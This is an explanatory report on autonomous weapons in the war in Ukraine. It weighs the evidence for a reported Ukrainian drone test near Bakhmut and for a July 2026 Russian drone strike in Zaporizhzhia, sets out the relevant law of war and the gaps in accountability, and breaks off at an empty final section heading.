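# The Bakhmut drone swarm, the Zaporizhzhia strike and the call for new rules on autonomous weapons

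## What is an autonomous weapon, and which rules already apply to it?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Two incidents in the war in Ukraine are central to a legal debate about such weapons. Near Bakhmut, in about mid-2024, ten Ukrainian drones reportedly killed at least two Russian soldiers whom no operator had selected as targets. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone flying without any link to an operator killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. That November, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argued in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that existing law may leave nobody answerable for deaths like these. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that field such weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

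### What makes a weapon autonomous

Official definitions of an autonomous weapon differ in wording but mostly agree. Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes the US Department of Defense's definition of a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, uses nearly the same definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also describes how these weapons work. Sensors measure heat, shape, movement or electromagnetic signals. Software compares the readings with a target profile, a general description of a kind of object, and a match triggers the strike. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know which object will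 trigger it, or exactly when and where.

An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence. A landmine that explodes under any vehicle that drives over it crudely fits the definition. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles with no operator input during the engagement. Mines aside, militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. A drone with a camera and image-recognition software extends autonomous targeting to roads used by both military and civilian trucks.

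In this report, an autonomous weapon is one that can choose its own target. News reports about drones tend not to distinguish this ability from flying without a pilot or steering onto a target that a human has chosen.

The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it can navigate without a pilot. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes Ukrainian drones that can work out where they are without GPS by scanning roads, rivers and the contours of the land with a camera and matching them against stored satellite images. A person may still have picked the exact building the drone flies to.

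Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone onto a chosen target. The operator marks, say, a truck on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last seconds of flight. According to *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn), the Ukrainian TFL-1 can continue by itself if the data link (the radio or cable connection to the operator) fails after a human has chosen the target. Because a person chooses the target, the US directive calls weapons of this kind semi-autonomous.

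The operator of an autonomous weapon supplies only a target class, meaning a kind of object the software can recognise, and usually an area to search. The software then chooses which truck or tank to attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone selected "a target category, not a victim" when they set it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station.

Sari discusses at length an ambiguity in the word "select". If choosing the class of target counts as part of selecting, then humans always do some of the selecting, so no weapon does all of it. If "selecting" means only the last step, such as finding one particular truck among the trucks, then the software does it alone, and the definition leaves out the human's choice of class.

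Diplomats have had to settle the same point in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers. Its member states discuss autonomous weapons there and decide by consensus, based on texts drafted by the Group of Governmental Experts.

The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's draft of December 2025, already treated a weapon as autonomous even where a human operator sets the parameters of the target. The group's chair confirmed this reading in September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final report, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session. A weapon still counts as autonomous, the chair said, if it is given a class of targets and determines for itself which of them to attack. The chair distinguished this from a specific group of targets, such as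 a particular formation, that the people planning the attack have identified themselves. The chair added that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers' purpose or its main function. On that reading, a drone that people usually fly by hand is an autonomous weapon if it has a mode in which it finds its own targets.

Human involvement also comes in degrees. Military writers speak of a human "in the loop" when a person must approve each strike, "on the loop" when the weapon acts unless a supervisor stops it, and "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene after launch. Almost all the autonomous weapons the ICRC surveyed in current military use have a supervisor who can call off an attack, but nobody can do so for a drone with no data link. AI decision-support systems sift intelligence and recommend targets to an officer but apply no force themselves, and the ICRC's *FAQ artificial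 intelligence in military domain* lists them separately from weapons.

### Why jamming favours drones that need no data link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the commands or the video until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. A pilot who loses the video can't see where the drone is going. Paul Schwennesen found in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with control signals had not broken Ukraine's small-drone fleet. Video was the acute weakness for both armies. An enemy can also disrupt GPS by drowning out the satellite signal or by spoofing, which means substituting a false one.

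An army can respond to jamming by protecting the drone's control link. Horowitz and colleagues note that Ukrainian units guide some attack drones through a fibre-optic cable. Radio noise does not affect light inside the glass fibre, but the drone can go no further than its cable.

Alternatively, the army can make the drone less dependent on the link. Terrain matching lets it navigate without GPS, and terminal guidance lets it complete its final approach without video, when losing the picture would otherwise waste the drone. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from a Washington think tank, put the strike success rate at roughly 10–20% without autonomous navigation and 70–80% for partially autonomous drones that had it.

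Terminal guidance does not help if the link drops before the operator has found a target, because the software has nothing to lock on to, and the drone is lost or has to turn back. A drone that can search for a class of target by itself can still strike. Jamming therefore pushes armies, Russia's as much as Ukraine's, towards drones that pick targets without a human. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) also cites speed and scale as motives, since one person can pilot only so many drones at once.

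### The law of war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. The same limits bind both sides, whoever started the war. Most of the rules that matter here are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Many are also customary law, which binds even states that never joined the Protocol. None of these rules mentions autonomous weapons, with the partial exception of those on landmines. But they apply regardless of technology, and the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) reaffirmed in 2019 that they cover autonomous weapons.

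Under the law of war, a soldier does not commit a crime merely by killing an enemy soldier in battle. The law limits who and what forces may attack, and sets how much care they must take.

The basic rule is distinction. Attackers may aim at combatants and military objectives, but never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a military radar contributes by its nature, while other objects qualify only temporarily. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back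 to carrying passengers. An attacker may strike it during the military trip but not afterwards, although it looks the same. In cases of doubt, attackers must presume under Additional Protocol I that a person is a civilian and that an object normally in civilian use, such as a house, is still in civilian use.

The principle of distinction makes indiscriminate attacks unlawful. These include firing without aiming at any specific military objective, and using a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A weapon that nobody could aim properly in any of its normal uses is unlawful in itself.

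Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a military target is unlawful if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. If an army truck is parked against the wall of an occupied house, destroying it may not justify the likely deaths inside, while destroying a headquarters in the same spot might. An attack is judged on what the attacker could reasonably foresee beforehand, so civilian deaths alone do not prove a breach, and a reckless attack is still unlawful if by luck no civilians are harmed.

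Attackers put both rules into practice by taking precautions. They must take constant care to spare civilians, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The most important precaution for autonomous weapons is target verification. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it must take every feasible step to confirm that its target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the duty is demanding but does not require certainty.

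When a person has chosen one particular truck, they clearly must verify the target before the attack. When they have chosen only "trucks", lawyers disagree about when verification must happen. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when a human activates the weapon, so the commander must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Sari says the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so nobody can fully meet it at activation.

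The law also forbids attacking combatants who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. Fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, known as denial of quarter, is forbidden too. A soldier's status can change within seconds, and there is no single agreed sign of surrender. Some states regard a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one getting ready to fire.

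Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC considers that the state must review the weapon again if later software changes alter how it selects or engages targets.

### Three kinds of accountability

All these duties fall on people and on the states or armed groups they fight for, not on the drone, which cannot stand trial. Small Wars Journal lists who might answer in its place: the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander who deployed the weapon, or the state that authorised it. The accountability gap is the claim that an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon may leave none of them answerable, a term with three legal meanings.

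Criminal punishment falls on a person. If a soldier shoots a prisoner, a court can send that soldier to prison, but only if the prosecutor proves both the act and the mental element of the crime. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, the mental element is normally intent and knowledge; some other courts accept recklessness for some crimes. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, the court can also convict the soldier's commander if the commander knew or should have known that troops were killing prisoners and failed to prevent or punish it.

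State responsibility falls on a country as a whole. If a state's army unlawfully shells a hospital in another country, the state must stop and make reparation, often in money. It must do so even if nobody finds out which gunner fired and nobody goes to prison.

A company can be liable under civil law. A driver whose new car crashes because its brakes were defective can sue the manufacturer for compensation. In many countries the driver has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the injury, not that anyone at the company meant harm or was careless.

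## What happened near Bakhmut, and how good is the evidence?

Everything publicly known about the Bakhmut test comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He described the test to *New Scientist* at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London, and the magazine published the story on 10 June 2026, about two years after the test. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, Smith describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now has a drone startup.

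### Kokhanovskyy's account

The fullest retelling is SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), an article on a military news site. The test used ten quadcopters, small drones with four rotors. They flew 3 to 5 km towards the front in roughly ten minutes, then entered what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which onboard AI software searched a set area for targets and attacked them.

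The operators chose an area and, in effect, made everything in it a target. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. After launch, the operators could not watch the attack or call it off. Kokhanovskyy said there was no video and "no connection to the drone at all".

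He can't have meant this literally. The software attacks only its target classes, and it will miss some objects in those classes, such as a truck under camouflage netting. Kokhanovskyy's widely quoted remarks do not list the classes, though the results suggest that they included vehicles and perhaps people.

Piloted drones flew over the area afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy put the losses at "a couple of soldiers, one truck". SOFX reports that no footage showed the ten drones hitting anything. Investigators concluded from what they found that those drones were responsible.

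Kokhanovskyy said that the test was a one-off and that nobody had put the drones into wider use. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, he blamed existing restrictions for the lack of progress since. Tom's Hardware reports that an academic who spoke to *New Scientist* concluded instead that the test must have shown that drones are militarily more effective with a human in the loop. Without results from the test, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

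### How strong is the evidence?

Sari, in *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok*, noted that Kokhanovskyy was the story's only source and that nobody had published independent verification. Many outlets have repeated the story, but they draw on the same interview and so add no evidence.

Some of them kept the uncertainty. The German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) uses *soll* in its headline to mark the claim as hearsay, and Semafor's *UN secretary general seeks ban on AI weapons* uses "reportedly". Others dropped it, such as OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), which calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. This entry in a database of AI incidents is dated one day after the *New Scientist* story, and its summary is labelled "AI generated".

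Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, so he has a business interest in an account in which the drones work and only the rules hold them back. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that need a human only at the last step, and he thinks Ukraine should change its rules against fully autonomous targeting. SOFX quotes him as saying, "I would love to operate without that restriction."

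On the other hand, he claimed a fairly small result for ten drones. The aviation journalist Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that Ukrainian officials at the event where he told the story were saying that humans have the final call, which seems an awkward setting in which to invent it. But Tom's Hardware reports that officials there also spoke of talks between the government and defence companies about loosening the rules, so the story may not have been as unwelcome as it seems.

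Ukraine's Ministry of Defence did not comment. Small Wars Journal returned to the story in August 2026 and called official confirmation unlikely, because Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. The ministry's silence is therefore weak evidence either way.

Sari's main doubt is about the test's design. Engineers test a weapon to learn how well it performs, but this test had no data link, no video and no observers in the target area. Sari also asked why the drones carried live explosives. A harmless payload could have shown just as well that the software could navigate and find targets, without the legal risk of testing it on enemy soldiers.

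Some of the missing evidence can be explained. A drone built to work under jamming can't depend on a video link, and the explosion would probably destroy any recording on board. The soldiers involved may have cared more about whether the drones hit anything than about measurements. Marton, an international relations scholar in Budapest, writes in *Lethal, autonomous weapons use in Ukraine / Halálos, autonóm fegyverhasználat Ukrajnában* that jamming may also explain the timing. In spring 2024 Russia began to use fibre-optic drones, and for a while it had the advantage in the drone war. Marton thinks autonomous drones were one way for Ukraine to catch up despite Russian jamming.

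However, piloted drones with working cameras reached the same area afterwards. Unless the jamming had eased by then, one of them could have filmed the attack from a distance. The published accounts don't explain why none did.

The only physical evidence in the story is the bodies and wrecked truck that the piloted drones found. The drones' cameras could not necessarily show what had hit them. Artillery, mines and ordinary piloted drones were also killing soldiers on this part of the front. To rule those out, investigators would want pictures of the truck intact shortly before the launch, or fragments of the quadcopters beside it. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a data link may leave few operator logs or videos to check.

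Most of the ten drones are also unaccounted for. Several may have hit the same truck, and others may have crashed or found nothing. Kokhanovskyy's statement that "everything it sees will be killed" goes well beyond his result, which doesn't count the targets the drones missed.

Still, the story is plausible. Smith writes that Ukrainian firms already field drones with terminal guidance, using cheap computers and fairly modest neural networks. In Smith's view, going from that to drones that attack anything recognisable in a defined area is more a question of doctrine than of engineering. Smith was describing 2026, and the software would have been cruder two years earlier, but it might still have been enough for what Kokhanovskyy described, particularly if the operators didn't need the drones to tell soldiers from civilians. It is reasonable to believe that some test of this kind took place,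 but the deaths are unverified.

### Where the accounts differ

Some of the discrepancies are harmless. Small Wars Journal in June placed the test near Bakhmut and in August placed it near Chasiv Yar, but Chasiv Yar is a town just west of Bakhmut, and SOFX and dev.ua name both. Kokhanovskyy's phrase was "a couple of soldiers", which Niles's article gives as two soldiers and dev.ua's as several.

The date matters more. SOFX writes that the test took place "during a Ukrainian counteroffensive", but that phrase is not in Kokhanovskyy's quoted remarks. Ukraine's large counteroffensive, which included attacks around Bakhmut, was in 2023. By mid-2024 Russia was attacking in this area, and the fighting had reached Chasiv Yar. SOFX may have got the background wrong. But if the test did take place during the 2023 counteroffensive, Marton's explanation of the timing fails, because Russia had not yet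 begun to use its fibre-optic drones.

The role of Kokhanovskyy's company is also unclear. Niles writes that the drones were "his aircraft" and that the company sent the piloted drones afterwards. dev.ua attributes the test to the Ukrainian military, and Tom's Hardware calls Kokhanovskyy a drone maker and technology supplier. Kokhanovskyy himself said "We tried it", and "we" could mean his company or his country. His account is more or less first-hand if his staff launched the drones and examined the scene, but if he only supplied equipment, he may have been passing on what soldiers told him.

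Castellanos-Jankiewicz's op-ed and Small Wars Journal both call the ten drones a swarm, but strictly speaking, drones form a swarm only if they coordinate with one another. *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, explains that a swarm needs a rule for combining its members' readings into a single action, and that people choose this rule long before the drones fly. The article contrasts this with Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases on 1 June 2025, which involved roughly 100 drones, each reportedly with its own pilot.

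Nothing in Kokhanovskyy's quoted remarks suggests that the ten quadcopters shared information. When he said there was no connection, he apparently meant the link to the operators, so he didn't rule out radio contact between the drones. But jamming could have disrupted that contact too, and his account makes equal sense if the ten drones searched the same area independently.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the law of war treats each attack as the product of one decision, whereas a swarm is decentralised and its attacks arise from the interaction of many sensors and machines. If the ten drones did not interact, the Bakhmut test does not illustrate that problem, because a person launched each drone into a chosen area and each then attacked by itself. The other problem he raises, that no human chose the particular target, still applies.

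His description differs from the source in other ways. He writes that the drones "slammed into a field", but Kokhanovskyy's quoted remarks mention only the soldiers and the truck, not where most of the drones ended up. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also presents the deaths as fact, without mentioning that this was a single test or that the drone maker he quotes is the only source for it. He does hedge the claim that these were the first killings by autonomous drones, writing "probably for the first time".

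### Were these the first such killings?

For well over a century, mines have killed soldiers whom nobody selected. The claim that the Bakhmut swarm was the first to do this therefore makes sense only for weapons that use AI, or at least go out and search for a target. Even among these there are earlier candidates.

The best known case comes from Libya. In 2020 the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord in Tripoli was fighting the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. A panel of experts reporting to the United Nations (2021) described how the war turned against Haftar. The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, these autonomous systems "were programmed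 to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which gave them a "fire, forget and find" capability. In the next paragraph of the report, the panel wrote that both kinds of weapon continually harassed Haftar's retreating units.

The panel did not say in this passage that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. It described no particular attack and gave no location or number of drones. The only date in the main paragraph is 27 March 2020, when the Tripoli government announced its offensive, which may be why news reports often speak of a Kargu-2 attack in March 2020. The panel used the word "casualties" in the following paragraph to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems.

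The panel also did not clearly state that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target. The word "or" leaves open which weapons hit the convoys and the troops, and "remotely engaged" could well describe drones under a pilot's control. The Kargu-2's programming allowed it to attack without a data link, but that does not show that it did so in a given strike. The evidence is also hard to check. The panel gave one list of sources for its whole account of how the fighting changed: confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media commentary.

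News coverage left out some of this uncertainty. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) quoted the panel's phrase about hunting down soldiers but cut the word "remotely". Axios acknowledged that it was unclear whether anyone had died, but suggested that the experts implied someone had. WRVO's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own Was Used* (2021) noted that the UN report does not explicitly mention any deaths from autonomous weapons.

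Even a wrecked Kargu-2 beside a body would not show whether the operator or the drone chose the target, because an operator can also control the drone directly. Marton describes a handheld controller with one button for a strike and another to abort. If the link fails after the operator presses "strike", the drone's software determines whether what it sees is the programmed target. Marton adds that an operator can launch the drone in autonomous mode from the start, as allegedly happened in Libya. Witnesses couldn't have told the difference, because "an autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one," according to *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an article from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

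The evidence for Bakhmut is better than that for the Libyan case in one respect, because a named person with apparent knowledge of the test says that the drones were in autonomous mode and that soldiers died. The Libyan case has the authority of a UN panel, but the panel claimed much less.

There are other candidates from Ukraine. Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* records a Ukrainian claim from 2023 that autonomous drones were hitting Russian targets without human oversight. According to dev.ua, reports from that year concerned attacks on vehicles rather than infantry. Marton points out that soldiers could have been killed inside those vehicles, and thinks the 2024 test was new because it targeted people directly. But even that is uncertain, because Kokhanovskyy's "a couple of soldiers, one truck" could mean that the drones attacked the truck and killed the soldiers in or near it.

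*The age of killer robots* (2024), a *New York Times* article reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper *The Star*, reported that autonomous drones had already hit Russian targets in combat. The *Times* relied on Ukrainian officials and on video it had verified. But the drones may have had only terminal guidance, and a video of a strike doesn't normally show whether a person or the software picked the target.

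SOFX calls the Bakhmut test the "first publicly acknowledged case", which is easier to defend than "first", provided that an acknowledgement by a drone maker counts. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) makes a narrower claim about the Zaporizhzhia strike, that it could be the first reported case in this war of a completely AI-driven system killing civilians. The victims of that strike have been named, and investigators had a drone to examine.

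## What happened in Zaporizhzhia, and what did the wreckage show?

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. The evidence for this strike is much better than for the Bakhmut test. The press has named the dead, officials recorded the attack the same day, and investigators recovered electronics from the drones. But Ukrainians hold most of this evidence, and nobody can be sure what the software was about to do when the drone crashed.

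### The attack

The drone was a Molniya ("lightning" in Russian), a mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, operators launched it towards its target, the gas station, and it flew in a group of about six. On its approach it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

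The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that Bubynets died in hospital.

Early reports gave lower death tolls. That afternoon the emergency services counted one dead and ten injured, Шподарева (2026) reported for a Ukrainian news site in *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі*. By evening the count was two dead and nine injured, five of them in hospital, according to Шподарева (2026) in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*. The injured included an eight-year-old boy. Both counts add up to eleven people, so the third victim was probably among the nine injured and died later.

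At first, officials described an ordinary attack. The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said a kamikaze drone had hit the grounds of a gas station and damaged cars there, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені*. The article does not mention AI. It lists several other attacks on the city in the previous four days, including one with guided bombs and a drone strike that killed a worker at a parcel office.

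The governor's account doesn't quite match the later one, in which the drone hit a wall on the way to the station. The wall may have been close enough for fragments to reach the cars, or another drone in the group may have hit the station. The published accounts don't explain what happened to the other drones.

### The evidence of autonomy

The claim that software had guided the drone reached a wide audience seven weeks later, on 24 August, when the *New York Times* published *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). The article relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that had examined the wreckage. They said people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where it was to choose for itself exactly what to hit.

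The drones had no antennas that an operator could have used to steer them. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the evidence by an independent Russian news outlet, adds that they carried video cameras. A remote pilot would have needed to receive the video, so it was presumably for a computer on board. Air defence officials also said that none of the roughly six drones was transmitting radio signals.

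Together, these findings make it very unlikely that a pilot controlled the drones by radio. A pilot could have used a fibre-optic cable, but investigators would then expect to find a spool, and the published accounts mention none. The radio silence also suggests that the drones were not exchanging data with one another, in which case they were not a swarm in the strict sense.

But many older models also fly without a pilot, to coordinates entered before launch. Investigators needed evidence about the Molniya's software to show that it was an autonomous weapon.

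They found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told Kramer that the module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module gave the drone enough computing power to recognise objects in video, but the same hardware could match terrain for navigation or run terminal guidance, so its presence alone doesn't show what it was used for. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) notes that Ukrainian military intelligence had found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile earlier that month. That doesn't prove that the missile picks its own targets either.

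The files on the module are stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials said the module was not encrypted, so they could open a set of terrain images used for navigation, and code that revealed its target classes, such as propane tanks.

The software was most likely meant to find a propane tank by itself, as the officials said. A drone that only flies to coordinates doesn't need code that recognises propane tanks, and terminal guidance requires a link through which an operator can mark a target, which these drones lacked. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

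Still, the code shows only what the drone could recognise, not what it had recognised when it crashed. Kramer's sources said its target was "most likely" propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz dropped that qualification when he wrote that the operators had set the drone to destroy the tanks. The drone may have been looking for a fuel pump, or may not have started searching.

Meduza also cites the fact that Russia launched the drones in large waves. This is weak evidence, since an army can launch piloted or preprogrammed drones the same way.

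### Who examined which drone?

Only the Ukrainian side is known to have examined the drone that killed the three civilians. Kramer writes that the forensic team studied wreckage from that strike and from others in the city. The *Times* reporters saw debris from two other drones, which had not exploded and were largely intact. They photographed the computer inside each one and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed they showed a Jetson Orin. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article.

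Nvidia's confirmation therefore identifies only the hardware in the two intact drones. Readers depend on Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them for information about what software was on those drones, where they came down, and what the fatal drone was carrying.

Tom's Hardware writes that investigators could read modules from the fatal attack as well as from intact test drones. If so, the terrain images and target classes are direct evidence about the drone that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy. But an explosion can easily destroy a small computer, and if the readable files came only from the intact drones, the case would depend on the fatal drone being of the same type and running the same software.

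That would still be a reasonable inference. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. According to Meduza, Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna.

Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons look reckless and in cutting off Russia's supply of Western electronics. Officials could settle much of the remaining doubt by letting independent specialists copy the files and publishing photographs that show the serial number on the fatal drone's module.

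Russia has offered no competing account. Yildirim wrote on 24 August that the Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident.

Nvidia told the *Times* that the Jetson Orin was a consumer-grade computer "sold to students, developers and startups for a wide range of beneficial applications". It said that it does not sell the module in Russia, though resellers offer it widely. In a statement to Yildirim, the company said that it cannot track products after selling them and would act if it found a customer violating US export controls.

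The hardware gives some clues to the supply route. Yildirim cites a *Times* report that the circuit board carrying the Nvidia chip had a "Made in China" stamp. The stamp shows where the board was made, but not who sold it to Russia. According to The Insider, the module in the cruise missile dated from March 2025, so it reached Russia after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions.

### A first documented case

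Bondar judged that this would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system had caused civilian deaths. That is compatible with the Bakhmut story, in which Ukrainian drones reportedly killed soldiers. It also leaves open the possibility of earlier deaths that nobody traced to an autonomous drone, since Russia had been running trials in the city for about two months.

Some outlets broadened the claim. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, wrote that experts believed these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia "without a human in the loop", without limiting the claim to civilians. CNN Brasil, in a subheading, called the strike the first time AI-operated equipment had killed anyone.

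OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) is another machine-written entry in the incident database that overstated the Bakhmut story. It says that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station", but people selected the gas station, and the drone crashed before it reached its target. A later entry, OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), records that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, expressed deep concern about the reports. It says the three deaths occurred "without human intervention", although people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station.

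### What caused the deaths?

A person caused these deaths by sending an armed drone to a city gas station in the morning. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. They did not know why Russia had chosen those targets for its tests.

Whatever the reason for the choice, it fitted a wider pattern of Russian attacks on gas stations, which Russia did not need AI to identify as targets. УНН's *росіяни від ранку атакують АЗС у Запоріжжі, є постраждалі* reported attacks on more than one gas station in the city that same morning. *Росія вдарила по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) reported that a strike on a gas station in the city three days later killed one person and injured three. The fuel company Ukrnafta (2026) said that Russian attacks had destroyed more than 30 of its stations in the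 first seven months of the year.

People had already chosen the gas station, so the software only had to pick an object there. If the station had several tanks, the software would have selected which one to hit. If there was just one, the operators had in effect chosen it, and the software would merely have found it.

This makes it less clear that the Zaporizhzhia strike used an autonomous weapon. Arguably, people had identified a specific group of targets, the tanks at one known gas station, and the chair of the CCW's expert group distinguished such a group from a target class. But if the same software could search a whole district for propane tanks, the Molniya would count as autonomous under the chair's interpretation, even though its operators had narrowed the search this time.

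The immediate cause of the deaths was a flight error. The drone hit a building and exploded beside people instead of at the station. Nobody has publicly explained the error. The software's terrain images may have shown the building's location but not its height. The operators may have programmed the route too low, or wind or damage may have pushed the drone off course.

A pilot watching live video might have seen the building and steered around it, so the lack of a pilot may have contributed to the deaths. But the pilot's role there would have been navigation, and the ICRC does not class a weapon as autonomous just because it navigates itself. A drone without recognition software, flying to fixed coordinates, could have hit the same wall.

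The software therefore did not select Bubynets, Svirin or Karpiy. No published evidence suggests that it identified them as targets, or even that it could recognise people. In the Bakhmut test, by contrast, the drones reportedly hit the kind of target they were meant to find.

Kramer's headline says that AI guided the drone "entirely", which is fair if it refers only to the flight. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer, "Machines are making decisions to strike." That is misleading in this case, because people decided to strike the gas station.

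If the drone had worked, it would have detonated an explosive charge against a propane tank or a pump at a gas station where there were probably customers and staff. The blast could have killed other people, perhaps more than died in the attack. The flight error may have changed who died, but the operators had already put civilians at risk by choosing that target.

### Has Ukraine opened a criminal case?

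There is no clear public record of a criminal case over the 6 July strike. Kramer's article describes a forensic examination of the weapon, but this does not prove that prosecutors are building a case, because such examinations also help with air defence and sanctions.

Ukrainian prosecutors probably opened a case, since they routinely do so after attacks on civilians, including minor ones. *Hostile attacks in the regions of Ukraine*, from the Prosecutor General's Office, records war-crime proceedings under Article 438 of Ukraine's Criminal Code after a drone attack injured one woman and damaged several buildings in a village in September 2025. Prosecutors were also investigating an attack on a gas station in the Kherson region that killed one person and injured five on 5 June 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Russian drone strikes gas station in Kherson region* (2026).

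Identifying a suspect is much harder than opening a case. Investigators may be able to trace the crew of a piloted drone by intercepting its control signal or video, but the Molniya transmitted nothing. However, its computer may hold a better record of what people decided before launch than an ordinary drone's would. If the module from the fatal drone is readable, the stored route could show which gas station the operators chose, and the code could show what they wanted the drone to hit there. Investigators would still have to find out who loaded those files and who ordered the attack.

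## How does a drone choose a target without an operator, and how common is this?

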